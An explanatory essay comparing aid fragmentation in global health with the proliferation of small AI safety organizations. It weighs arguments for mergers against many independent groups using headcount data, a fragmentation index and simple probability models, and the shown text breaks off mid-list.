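# Coordination costs of many small nonprofits: lessons from global health for AI safety

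## What fragmentation means, and how the two fields are organized

In the study of foreign aid, fragmentation means that the money or work in one place or field is divided among many separate bodies, each with a small share. Global health has been fragmented for decades. A health ministry in a poor country may deal with 25 or more foreign donors at once, as well as United Nations agencies and charities, each with its own budget year, forms and priorities. Governments and agencies have tried many reforms to get these bodies to work together, and researchers have studied the results.

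AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, is a younger and far smaller field than health aid. It too consists mostly of small organizations, and their number is growing fast. Their funders and leaders disagree about whether they should merge, multiply, or let funders coordinate their work. Health aid organizations have long faced the same choice, but the two fields differ in who pays, who does the work and who has authority over it.

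### Who does what in health aid

Spicer, Agyepong and colleagues (2020), in *‘It’s far too complicated’*, reviewed 68 publications and interviewed twenty experts to find out why health aid stays so fragmented. Much of their evidence is testimony, and it predates the large American aid cuts of 2025, but it gives a good picture of who is involved.

Donor governments supply much of the money. They can spend it through their own agencies (bilateral aid) or pay it into international bodies (multilateral aid). The Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor countries, had thirty members when Spicer's team wrote, and China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had set up aid agencies outside it. Some donors work in more than fifty countries.

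A global health initiative is a large fund or alliance with a set health mandate. Gavi, for example, helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, and the Global Fund pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Many of these initiatives were set up in the late 1990s and early 2000s and promised to bring existing donors together around a common aim. By 2009 there were about a hundred, almost all "vertical", meaning they dealt with particular health problems and left the rest of a country's health system to others. Rich countries commonly pay into the Global Fund while keeping their own HIV programmes, so the Global Fund added another funding channel when it could have replaced several.

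The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, sets standards, and its constitution makes it "the directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". But it cannot make donors follow its lead, and it competes for influence with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and with the World Bank, which has far more money. Private foundations matter too, above all the Gates Foundation, which helps fund the WHO, the World Bank and many other bodies in the field. Charities and other civil society groups run programmes on the ground, lobby, and sometimes hold seats on the boards of the big funds.

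Recipient governments are at the other end of the chain. A health ministry usually runs the public clinics, employs the nurses and writes the national health plan, so an outside programme must either work through the ministry or operate alongside it. The aid literature therefore separates two kinds of coordination. *Harmonisation* is coordination among donors, and *alignment* is the fit between what donors do and the recipient country's priorities and systems. Donors can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, five agencies might agree on a shared reporting form that has nothing to do with the one the ministry already uses.

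The number of organizations in a field depends on what counts as one. Spicer and colleagues cite a list of 203 global health actors in 2018, up from around fifty in 1960, which works out to growth of about 2.4% a year. They also cite an estimate of 37,000 civil society organizations by 2000. The two figures measure different things, and anyone counting AI safety organizations has the same problem.

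### What AI safety organizations do

Technical groups study the inner workings of AI models (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or look for ways to train and supervise models safely. Policy groups produce research and proposals for governments, and advocacy groups campaign. Other organizations support the rest by training newcomers, providing desks, running payrolls and giving out grants. The directory announced in *Map of AI Safety v2* sorts its entries into 16 categories, including blogs, newsletters and podcasts. The field has no equivalent of a health ministry. Governments run a few of the organizations, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but none of them writes a plan that the others have to fit into.

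### The costs of working separately

"Fragmentation" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. Spicer and colleagues use it to mean poor or absent coordination, so fifty agencies that all follow one plan are not fragmented. Most aid statistics use the sense given at the start, division into small shares. In that sense the fifty agencies are fragmented however well they cooperate. This definition suits an argument about mergers better, because the argument then has to show that fragmentation is harmful instead of assuming it.

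Proliferation is growth in the number of separate organizations, or one donor's spread over many recipients. It usually increases fragmentation, but a country can end up with both more donors and more concentrated aid if the new donors are tiny and the largest donor expands at the same time.

Suppose ten donors support clinics in the same district, and each wants an application, quarterly reports, an annual audit and a visit. The district health office then writes forty reports a year instead of the four a single donor would want. These are transaction costs, the costs of making and running each funding agreement. Donors bear them too, because their staff have to read the reports.

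Coordination costs are the time and money that separate bodies spend on fitting their work together, plus the losses when they fail to. They include the monthly meeting at which the ten donors agree on who will supply which clinic, and the loss when bed nets reach one village twice and the next not at all. The double delivery is also an example of duplication, in which two bodies do the same work and the second adds little. Deliberate replication, such as a second laboratory rerunning an experiment to check the result, may add a great deal. In research the two can look alike from outside, which makes duplication harder to establish in AI safety than in a delivery of bed nets.

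Several standard arrangements aim to reduce these costs. In a merger, two or more organizations join under one board, management and budget. A pooled fund collects money from several donors and grants it through one process. In a sector-wide approach, or SWAp, donors agree to support one government-led health plan, often with shared funding and reporting. In emergencies, the humanitarian system uses the cluster approach, in which one lead agency coordinates all the groups working in a sector such as health or shelter. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity provides a project with legal status, payroll and administration, while the project's staff carry out the work.

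### Many funders, or many organizations

Fragmentation can occur among funders or among the organizations they fund. Funders are fragmented when twenty donors pay for one ministry's programme, and recipients are fragmented when one foundation pays for forty research groups. Most aid statistics record each donor's share of the money, so they measure fragmentation among funders. The AI safety debate is mostly about fragmentation among the organizations that do the work, many of which apply to the same few funders. Evidence that a country suffers from having twenty donors is therefore not direct evidence that a foundation should have fewer grantees.

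Some organizations belong to both levels. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who mapped the field for the training programme MATS, gives the example of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. This nonprofit helps Coefficient Giving, a large funder, administer grants, and it manages research expenses for 26 university groups. Some of its work concerns risks other than AI, and the contractor found it hard to decide how much of its budget to assign to AI safety.

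The usual measure of fragmentation comes from the economics of monopoly. Economists take each firm's share of a market, square it and add up the squares, and the total is the Herfindahl index. Subtracting it from one gives a fragmentation index:

$$F = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is donor $i$'s share of the aid and $n$ is the number of donors. If one donor gives 70% of a country's aid and three others give 10% each, the squared shares are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. They add up to 0.52, so the index is 0.48. With ten equal donors, each squared share is 0.01 and the total is 0.10, so the index is 0.90. With only one donor, the index is zero. $F$ is also the chance that two dollars of aid came from different donors, if they are drawn at random and the first is put back before the second is drawn.

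Squaring gives large donors most of the weight, which makes the index a poor guide to paperwork. If each of the three smaller donors in the country with the 70% donor were replaced by ten that give 1% each, the ministry would have 31 donors instead of four and perhaps eight times as many agreements to manage, yet the index would rise only from 0.48 to 0.51. Transaction costs depend mainly on the number of agreements, so a study that finds no harm from a higher index could have missed a burden on the ministry's staff. The index also doesn't measure whether donors cooperate. Ten equal donors score 0.90 whether they run ten separate programmes or put all their money into one pooled fund.

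### Counting the possible links

A simple piece of arithmetic makes large numbers of organizations look alarming. Each of $n$ organizations could be in touch with $n-1$ others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Ten organizations have 45 possible pairs, and 67 have 2,211. Adding a 68th organization creates 67 more possible pairs, for a total of 2,278, so a 1.5% increase in organizations produces a 3% increase in pairs. When there are many organizations, doubling their number roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

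This is an upper limit on the number of two-way relationships, not an estimate of how much work coordination takes. The 203 global health actors have 20,503 possible pairs but far fewer actual relationships, because most pairs have no reason to talk when their work is unrelated. If each of 67 organizations kept up with five others, there would be about 168 links, and the total would grow only in proportion to the number of organizations. One conference or well-run mailing list can reduce the number further by replacing hundreds of separate conversations. Links also vary in the time they take, from an occasional email to a joint project that takes up half of somebody's week.

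The formula does show how coordination costs could grow faster than the group itself when its organizations' work is interdependent. Any estimate of those costs has to start with the number of such groups and the size of each.

### How big the AI safety field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the fullest public count. McAleese searched for organizations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). The revised count has 67 active technical organizations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500, for a total of about 1,100 people, compared with an estimated 400 in 2022. The first version, from September 2025, had 68 technical organizations with 620 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489. McAleese revised it after a reader noticed that one group was on the technical list twice.

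The number of technical organizations has grown by about 24% a year, enough to double in a little over three years. That is ten times the long-run growth rate of the list of global health actors, though from a later and smaller start. McAleese estimates that technical FTEs have grown by 21% a year, and non-technical organizations and staff by about 30%. The data cannot show whether the typical technical group is shrinking, even though technical staff have grown more slowly than technical organizations. The model assigns each organization its 2025 headcount from the year it was founded, so it leaves out any growth or decline within an organization.

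Most of the groups are very small. The revised technical table has 69 rows, three of them for groups that have closed. The remaining 66 groups have a total staff of 604, with a median of 5 FTEs and a mean of about 9. (The text gives 67 active groups, presumably because the total was not updated when the duplicate row was removed.) Thirty-eight of the 66 have five people or fewer and together employ about a fifth of the total staff, while the six largest employ more than a third. The fragmentation index for these headcounts is 0.97, the same as for about 31 organizations of equal size. The non-technical groups are somewhat larger, with a median of 8 FTEs across the 45 rows shown in the post.

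Many of these organizations could not merge with one another even if they wished to. A rough sorting of the 66 active technical groups by type gives this:

| Type of body | Groups | FTEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large AI developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta) | 4 | 90 |
| Government bodies | 2 | 51 |
| University groups | 17 | 136 |
| Independent nonprofits and startups | 43 | 327 |

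Nearly half of the technical staff work inside a company, a government or a university, where a charity's board has no authority. The last row still mixes nonprofits with businesses such as Goodfire, an interpretability company with 29 FTEs. The median in that row is again 5, so the typical group is still tiny when professors and their students are excluded.

Counting pairs within each topic also gives much smaller numbers than 2,211. McAleese lists ten active groups under interpretability, which makes 45 possible pairs, and three under evaluations, which makes three pairs. Some work spans topics, but two groups are most likely to run the same experiment unknowingly when they work on the same topic.

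The count has other flaws, and readers of the post found several. Five names are active on both lists, among them OpenAI, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety, so adding the two lists counts them twice. The non-technical list also includes Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, even though it is a funder. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the table has 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks in question. Other readers named absent policy groups, and one thought dozens of organizations were missing. McAleese accepted that the figures cover people at AI safety organizations and leave out many who do such work elsewhere. Some errors raise the count and others lower it,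 but the omissions are probably larger, so the true number of groups is likely higher.

In the spring of 2026, MATS commissioned a fuller map that would cover headcount and annual spending. The contractor who did the work published only *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, without totals, and expected MATS to release a formal report later in the year. The notes explain why any count will be imprecise. The same person may hold senior or advisory posts at several organizations, often because that person funds them. Many websites are for organizations that somebody started one weekend and never took further. The China AI Safety and Development Association has 10 FTEs in the 2025 table but no staff according to the notes, which describe it as a network through which existing Chinese institutions represent their country abroad.

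## The case for fewer and larger organizations

More than half of technical AI safety groups have five people or fewer. Ozzie Gooen, whose own research nonprofit had two, argues in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (2023) that groups this small waste much of their people's time and talent. He was writing about effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. When readers discussed which groups could merge, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he would think of the small AI groups and named fourteen, including Redwood Research, Apollo and Epoch.

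### Gooen's argument

In EA, a few funders pay for many small organizations, a combination Gooen believes is unusual. A field with many different donors has an obvious reason to have many charities, since each donor can back a different one. That reason mostly disappears when a few like-minded donors supply most of the money.

The first disadvantage of small organizations on Gooen's list is inflexibility. A company can staff a new project with people from existing teams. His example is the first version of Amazon Prime, which Amazon built in under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly assign the right people to it. Nobody has that authority over twenty separate nonprofits. Their directors are especially hard to move, because many of them personally hold the relationship with the funder. Employees who want to try different work, even for a few months, usually have to resign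 and apply elsewhere, which can take half a year.

Each group also has to arrange its own payroll, legal advice, IT, security and human resources. Gooen spent months choosing accountants and setting up payments for his organization, QURI. Many founders lack the skill or interest for this work, so its quality varies and recruits can't be sure of a decently run workplace. QURI later took fiscal sponsorship from Rethink Priorities, a larger research group. Gooen considers the arrangement a success, but says sponsorship provides only part of what a parent organization would, and the sponsor has little room for more projects.

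Every nonprofit needs a board. Large organizations leave most decisions to full-time managers who have some training and report to a superior. Board members usually do the job on the side, often unpaid, and the team they oversee has often chosen them.

Failing projects also last longer when each is its own nonprofit. A large organization can end a project quickly and give its good staff other work. A nonprofit with a single mission would have to close, and Gooen thinks its leaders more often find reasons to carry on. A funder who has lost interest tends to say politely that the project isn't a fit and suggest trying other funders. The group waits two to six months for each decision, goes through one or two more funding rounds, and may end up as a "zombie" with most of its staff gone and just enough money to stay open.

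Greg S, a reader who manages a small EA organization in Australia, said that a movement split into many groups has less influence on policymakers than its size warrants. He would like funders to concentrate their Australian funding in one or a few main organizations. Another reader, Angelina Li, thought policy groups might have good reasons not to associate closely with one another. Neither gave an example of a policy won or lost because groups were united or separate.

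Gooen would have new teams start inside existing organizations, in something like a company's research division, and become independent later if they had a strong reason to. He doesn't want a single central organization. He would also like more fiscal sponsorship and more mergers, though he notes that nonprofits can't easily compensate displaced executives with large payouts, as companies can. He wrote the essay quickly and told readers to be very skeptical of it. It relies on his own experience and on comparisons with technology companies, and has no data on how EA organizations of different sizes perform.

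### The same argument in global health

Sania Nishtar, the chief executive of Gavi, makes a similar complaint about the big health agencies. She told the news site Devex that each means well but comes to a country with its own budget line, bank accounts and policies, and with "our own audits, our own human resource, our own country visits" (Ravelo, 2026, *Sania Nishtar*). In *The Gavi Leap*, Nishtar (2025) partly blames mission creep, in which agencies take on extra work in response to crises, donors' priorities and competition until their mandates overlap. She would give each agency a narrow mandate and an end date.

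In January 2026 she went further, proposing, in Gavi's (2026) summary, that global agencies do only what individual countries cannot, such as supporting people in conflict zones. She also proposed that they merge their operations within countries and hand them over to national governments. Gavi calls combining work on the ground "merger at the last mile", but its first steps leave the agencies' boards and budgets separate. Gavi (2025) committed to aligning its grant cycles with those of other funds and to a shared approach to investing in health systems, which covers about $1.5 billion of its own money over five years. It also promised joint malaria support with the Global Fund in at least 80% of the countries that have introduced the malaria vaccine.

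Borowitz, Zhao and Leroueil (2026), three economists writing as guests on the blog of the campaign group Results UK, want to merge parts of the institutions. Borowitz was once the Global Fund's chief economist. The three would start with the money that Gavi and the Global Fund each spend on strengthening health systems, meaning the staff, supply chains and data that every health programme needs. Gavi, the Global Fund and the smaller agency Unitaid each have their own departments for health financing, supply chains, monitoring and data, and their country teams do nearly identical analysis. Ministries have the same conversation about the same health workers several times. The agencies also lose bargaining power by buying separately.

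The economists would keep immunisation policy and decisions about particular diseases separate. They say that resistance has been strongest when reformers could not explain what would stay the same. Critics object that the funds' supply chains are too different to combine, and the economists reply that those differences belong to the present arrangement, which consolidation would change. Others fear that countries would lose control over their own programmes, but Borowitz and colleagues think a government has less control when it must deal with several institutions at once. They want donors to make consolidation a condition of the next replenishment, the round in which donors pledge several years of funding, but they do not estimate how much it would save.

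Merger had little support among those who would have to approve it. Gavi's board and two Global Fund committees had asked staff to give it low priority, according to a Global Fund board paper (2026). Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *Dismissing Geneva Mergers, Global Fund’s Dybul Wants To Focus On Country Capacity* that the fund's incoming head agreed.

The health reformers focus on funders and Gooen focuses on grantees, so the savings from mergers go to different people. Merging two health funds saves time for the ministry that deals with both. Most of the savings from merging two AI safety groups go to the groups themselves, though their funder also has one fewer application to read.

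### The argument as three premises

The case for consolidation needs three premises:

1. Much overhead is fixed per organization, so having fewer organizations reduces it.
2. Staff and money are worth more when they can move quickly to where they are needed.
3. Managers inside one organization move them better than funders and boards do.

The first premise supports only shared services, since ten independent groups can use one payroll office. The second requires someone with the authority to reassign people and money, but that could be a funder. The case for larger organizations therefore also depends on the third.

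### Fixed overheads

If every organization, whatever its size, needs half of one person's time for accounts, legal filings and board meetings, that work takes up a tenth of the staff in a group of five and a hundredth in a group of fifty. On that assumption, the 43 independent nonprofits and startups in the 2025 count of technical AI safety groups, with 327 staff, would need 21.5 full-time staff for it. If they merged into ten organizations, they would need five, a saving of about 5% of their staff. The half-time figure is only a guess, and the larger organizations would need managers and personnel departments that the small ones do without. Still, the example suggests that overheads alone are a fairly weak reason to merge.

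The figures from health aid are similar in size. Gavi's *From global reform to country leadership* (2026) puts the cost of avoidable fragmentation at 2–5% of what global health initiatives spend each year. It also estimates that frontline health workers spend 30–45% of their time on reporting and documentation across systems that don't match, though some of that time must go to records that a clinic would have to keep even with one funder.

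Some overhead is not fixed. Gavi is cutting its contracts from 700 to about 60, and Ravelo reported that its reforms had reduced operating costs by 40% and staff by a third, without a merger. In *The Gavi Leap has reached an inflection point*, Nishtar (2026) wrote that Gavi was still on track to deliver more than a billion vaccine doses that year. This is the chief executive's own account, and falling donations forced some of the cuts. Even so, eliminating nine in ten contracts suggests that Gavi had been creating much of its own paperwork.

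Separate organizations can also share some costs. Before Gavi and the Global Fund moved into the same building in Geneva, Gavi expected to save a net $8 million over ten years, or 18%, according to Devex's *Global Fund and Gavi to become roommates in cost saving drive*. The saving is welcome, but it averages $800,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the roughly $2 billion a year Gavi now raises.

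Audits, one of Nishtar's examples, proved harder to combine. Aidspan, a publication that follows the Global Fund, reported that auditors from the two funds worked in the same country during the same three weeks and stayed at the same hotel. They shared intelligence and gave the health ministry some joint messages, but found too little overlap in how the funds operated for a joint audit to add value. Borowitz and colleagues would presumably reply that a full merger might create that overlap. Even then, the savings would come only after the funds had rebuilt their operations.

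Gooen discussed overheads around 2021 with Max Dalton, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Dalton agreed that they mattered, and said the centre already handled operations for several other projects. Together its legal entities had more than 40 full-time staff, nearly 100 people on the payroll and turnover above $20 million. The projects therefore got many of the savings of a large organization while keeping their own goals, but sharing legal entities later caused them trouble.

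### Movable staff and money

Start-ups are an obvious counterexample, but Gooen thinks they only seem to get more done with fewer people, because most of what they build fails or serves a tiny market. He pointed out that the companies backed by the investor Y Combinator since 2005 were together worth $600 billion, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. Ben West, another reader, preferred to compare growth rates. Airbnb's value had risen about 46,000-fold since Y Combinator invested, while Apple's had risen 90-fold.

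Apple and Airbnb are both famous successes, so comparing them provides little evidence about ordinary companies. West also found that Y Combinator's companies as a whole grew substantially faster than the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, but he thought start-ups were perhaps only a bit more efficient on average.

Company valuations are a poor guide to research. Joel McGuire, who worked at a tiny research organization, quoted more relevant evidence from a 2023 paper by the economists Akcigit and Goldschlag. The paper found that when an inventor joins an established firm rather than a young one, the inventor's earnings rise by 12.6% and innovative output falls by 6 to 11%. Gooen questioned why large firms wouldn't reorganize to take advantage of decentralization if it were so productive. He also suspected that the measure missed inventions with wide influence. These doubts are reasonable,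 but he had no figures of his own, and the paper is the best evidence on research that either side produced. The difference it found is fairly small, though, and better support or quicker reassignment might make up for it.

Some readers doubted that flexibility helps much. Nick Laing, who runs a small health charity in northern Uganda, thinks a charity should do one thing for years and get good at it. He hesitates to hire people from big aid charities because he finds they have learned to work slowly. Dalton thought the Centre for Effective Altruism had learned less when it made grants, ran events and did several other things at once. He also noted that GiveWell, a highly successful charity evaluator, took nine years to reach 20 staff. Gooen replied that organizations can take on more as they mature, as Apple did with watches. Nishtar and Gooen both favour consolidation, but her call for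 narrow mandates puts her closer to Dalton on this point.

A team can focus on a narrow problem without being a separate organization. Think Global Health's *Global Health Reform for Communities Over Institutions* warns that consolidation is a gamble, and cites the small team behind Médecins Sans Frontières' Access Campaign, which spent more than two decades challenging patent barriers to medicines. But that team worked inside one of the world's largest medical charities. Gooen recommends the same arrangement, saying that big organizations can give their teams a lot of independence.

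Greg S made the most practical argument for pooling staff. If ten organizations each get a six-month grant to hire one researcher on a short contract, an organization's work stops when its researcher falls ill or leaves. With the same money, a single organization could employ five people for a year and reassign work among them. Jason, a reader who wrote several of the most detailed objections, replied that short contracts come from short grants. He said funders could give small groups longer grants, and a large organization on six-month grants would be no better off. Greg S mostly agreed, but a larger team still copes better with illness and resignations, however long the grants last.

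Money can be harder to move than people. Jason imagined a merger of twenty tiny groups in which donors still reserved 75% of the funds for particular projects, and the other 25% paid for shared costs. The new organization would have almost no money to reallocate, and it could move staff only if the receiving project had money to pay them. So a merger provides the flexibility Gooen wants only if donors also loosen their grant restrictions.

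### Managers, boards and funders

Many people in EA dislike middle management and see small organizations as a way to avoid it. Gooen answers that somebody still has to get a lot of people working towards compatible goals, and that in EA boards and funders now do that job. He had told Dalton that it is easier to find someone trustworthy to manage a project than someone trustworthy to found a nonprofit, and easier to replace a manager than a founder.

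Another reader, Mo Putera, raised a stronger objection than simple dislike, quoting an essay by Raemon on what happens as organizations add layers of management. Raemon thinks each stage of growth gives people a little less contact with reality and a little more reason to make their work look good. The danger is greatest where progress is hard to measure, and he names AI alignment as such a field. Gooen replied that he was proposing to arrange existing staff differently, not to hire many more people. This doesn't answer the objection, because merging small groups adds layers of management even when it adds no staff.

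Joel Tan, who runs an organization, pointed out that founders may also work harder for one that feels like their own. Gooen said his motivation would depend on the parent organization. He would be less motivated in a mediocre one, but he had liked much about starting QURI's work inside an Oxford research institute and has since found working in a tiny team lonely.

Jason worried most that consolidation would concentrate power. He suggested merging small groups into a society with 50 to 500 members who would elect its board, and excluding anyone recently affiliated with the movement's main centres of power. Gooen was open to such elections if the people in charge could still act quickly. Dalton was concerned that his own centre had once come close to being a single point of failure for the whole movement. Gooen thought the funders already were one. They are few and closely coordinated, so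 if they go wrong, having many small grantees will not help much.

That reply complicates Gooen's own case, because if a shared funder already makes twenty groups resemble departments of one organization, merging them should change little. Gooen answers that funders may have a manager's authority without the time to use it. EA's funders had few staff for the amount they gave away, and he compared them with the Gates Foundation, which had about 1,600. The third premise therefore depends on how funders work, which they could change by hiring more people.

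The best example for opponents of consolidation is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Effective Ventures, the charity that had grown out of the shared legal entities Dalton described, housed several EA projects, and the collapse caused problems for all of them, including some that had nothing to do with FTX. Gooen denied that this proved Effective Ventures was too large. He guessed that it had about 100 employees, compared with 1,155 at the American Civil Liberties Union.

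Those numbers show that much larger nonprofits can function, but the problem was that one legal entity held many unrelated projects, so a claim against one put the others at risk. That can happen to an organization of thirty people as easily as to one of a thousand. Jason would therefore keep risky projects in separate legal entities with few assets, and Effective Ventures later broke up. Gooen goes some way towards accepting this in the exceptions he makes. He would keep a project separate if it could seriously damage a larger organization's reputation or expose it to legal claims, or if its main job was to evaluate other organizations.

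## The case for many independent organizations

Gooen wants most new teams to start inside existing organizations. Marius Hobbhahn agreed in 2023 that joining an established group is normally wiser than founding one, because newcomers get mentors and avoid much of the risk. But he thought AI safety was an exception, because its organizations were turning away many good applicants and he didn't expect them to grow fast enough to hire those applicants.

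### More people than places

Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of deception, and he warned that this biased him. He thought Apollo's applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. He guessed, without a solid method, that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

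Some rejected applicants could do independent research on a grant, but people with families or established careers rarely take that risk. Hobbhahn therefore thought a new organization would do the field little harm even if it failed. Most of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and they would leave with skills that another group could use. The founders are more likely to have found safety work elsewhere, because they are often the people existing groups would most like to hire.

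Hobbhahn also thought time was short. He argued that making AI safe might take hundreds of thousands of people if it is as hard as building the atomic bomb or reaching the moon, and he estimated that the field had between 100 and 500. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years and thought existing organizations could do so only every four years. Actual growth has been far slower than both rates. In the 2025 count, technical staff grew by an estimated 21% a year, which implies a tenfold increase in about twelve years. The number of technical organizations grew slightly faster than their staff, so founding more of them has not yet produced the growth he wanted.

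Magdalena Wache, replying to Hobbhahn, suggested why existing groups grow slowly. She had once assumed that they should expand, since they already had managers and operations staff. After talking to a few people who worked at them, she concluded that expansion is much harder than it looks. A larger group is harder to manage and slower to change direction, and its overheads may not fall by much. Trouble in one project can also damage the reputation of the others. Ordinary companies push their staff to work long hours when they could hire more people part-time, and Wache took this as a sign that they have the same difficulty. She declared no stake in the question, but her evidence is a handful of conversations.

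Her argument applies to mergers as well as to hiring. Ten groups of five people have 100 possible pairs of colleagues, while one organization of fifty has 1,225. Most of those pairs would never need to talk, but people who share a budget and a director have more to settle with one another than people who don't.

### Founders and field-builders

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, blames part of the slow growth on status. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argues that researchers and prolific writers get more prestige, and often better pay, than people who start organizations, so potential founders take research jobs. He also thinks people who worry about AI tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, unlike the typical founder. Kidd describes the essay as a set of poorly substantiated "hot takes" and declares a conflict of interest, since he would gain from the higher status he recommends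 for founders.

Kidd's main evidence is that applications to be a MATS mentor grow by 50% a year, while the number of researchers in the field grows by only 25%. He would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would be about six times larger. The field is growing too slowly to meet his goal, but these figures don't show that a lack of founders is the reason.

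A critic who had long assessed grant applications agreed that more people should found organizations, but found Kidd's reasons weak. If size were the aim, people could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the research group FAR AI, which can take on many people. The critic also pointed out that safety groups don't lose customers when their work is useless, as start-ups do, and can continue with a bad plan for as long as their donors like it. Inexperienced founders might also end up selling training environments to the AI companies. Kidd knew of only two firms that had done so, compared with about 150 organizations promoting AI safety, but the critic replied that the trade had only just become profitable.

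They also disagreed about the quality of participants. Kidd said that MATS had become more selective, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of technical ability had risen. The critic thought recent participants understood the dangers of AI less well than the early ones, and noted that a large increase in applicants lowers the acceptance rate regardless of who is accepted. Both may be right, because a programme can select people who are better programmers but have thought less about AI risk.

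Asya Bergal goes further in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She thinks many of the latest hires at larger organizations, including Redwood, Epoch and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding a capacity-building group or joining one early. Such groups bring people into the field through courses, university groups, events and writing. Her list of larger organizations also includes Apollo, which had been a new venture about three years before. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds capacity-building groups, which gives her an interest in the conclusion but also an unusually good view of the evidence. The team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

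She argues that a researcher who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career in the field nearly doubles their own contribution. The gain shrinks if the friend is less able or would have joined anyway. One of Kidd's readers added that recruits often slip into easier problems that don't matter. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and could lose staff if people took Bergal's advice, told Bergal that anyone able to do such work should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many people were able to. Her case also partly supports larger organizations, since she urges readers to apply for jobs at two existing groups, Constellation and Kairos.

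### Ten chances of success

Hobbhahn thought nobody could reliably predict who would do the most valuable work, so the field should spread its bets. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of a major success, and the failure of one has no bearing on the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If a larger organization spent the same money on a single attempt, it would need a 65% chance of success to do as well.

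Real groups often fail for the same reason. All ten might depend on one assumption, for example that a research method will still work on more capable models, or that a particular funder will keep paying. Let $q$ be the chance that the assumption holds. If it doesn't, every group fails. If it does, each succeeds independently with probability $p/q$, which keeps its overall chance at $p$. For $n$ groups, the chance of at least one success is then

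$$q\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\right)^{n}\right]$$

With ten groups and an overall chance of 10% each, the results are:

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Each group's chance if it holds | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 59% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The last column also gives the success rate a single larger attempt would need. That rate can never exceed the value in the first column, so adding more groups can't make up for a doubtful assumption they all share.

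In every row the average number of successes is one. Correlation therefore matters most when a single success is enough, as with a safety method that every AI company could adopt. It matters less when successes add up, as when ten groups each train newcomers. The calculation assumes that a small group does its work as well as a large one would. If weak management cut each group's chance of success to 7%, ten fully independent groups would have a 52% chance of at least one succeeding.

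AI safety groups do have a lot in common. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. These figures may be too high, because the team found some respondents through the programmes themselves and all respondents knew who was running the survey. They also mostly reflect experiences from 2020–2022. Bergal presents the survey as evidence that capacity-building works, but it also suggests that many people in the field learned about the problem from the same few places.

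Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo, for example, would not exist without MATS, where he developed its research agenda and found early colleagues, and that its starting capital came from AI safety philanthropists. People with the same training can still disagree, and MATS tries to choose mentors with varied research interests. Sharing a funder limits independence more, because even a group with an original idea must close if its money stops.

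### Replication, competition and waste

The value of a replication depends partly on how many checks came before it. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and an experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time. One positive result raises that chance to 80%, a second independent one raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%. The second experiment is worth a lot if people are about to rely on the claim, but the third is worth much less. If the second laboratory repeats a flaw in the first one's method, its agreement may add nothing.

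Evidence from biomedicine suggests that independence matters. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked more than 51,000 published claims about how drugs affect genes against a separate programme of large-scale experiments. The experiments were less likely to confirm claims from centralized communities. But a centralized community can contain many separate organizations, so founding another AI safety group helps only if it thinks and works differently from the others.

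Hobbhahn suggested that a new group without its own agenda could spend a year replicating and extending other people's work. That would train its staff and check results, provided it chose results that somebody would act on. Other kinds of duplication are harder to defend, such as when two groups build the same test because neither knew about the other, or ten groups each work out how to run a payroll.

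Competition can be useful when the competitors offer different things. 80,000 Hours and Probably Good both give career advice, but Angelina Li, one of Gooen's readers, described them as taking quite different bets. She thought such groups would compete more productively as separate organizations than as rival projects within one. Gooen replied that it is almost as awkward for one funder to pay for two competitors. But a funder can support two groups that take opposite sides on a proposed law, while a single organization would usually have to pick a side.

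### Looking for organizations to merge

Li wanted people to test the argument for mergers on particular cases. She took a list of organizations connected with effective altruism, set a timer for ten minutes, and tried to think of a sensible merger or reorganization for each small one. This was harder than she expected. She came up with a central support organization for animal advocacy groups and a shared back office for charities that promote effective giving in different countries, but she wasn't sure either was a good idea.

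She found several reasons for groups to stay apart:

- Regional groups may lose local trust if they seem to belong to a foreign organization. Jason, another reader, added that in many countries donors get tax relief only on gifts to a charity incorporated there.
- Policy groups may benefit from not having close ties to one another.
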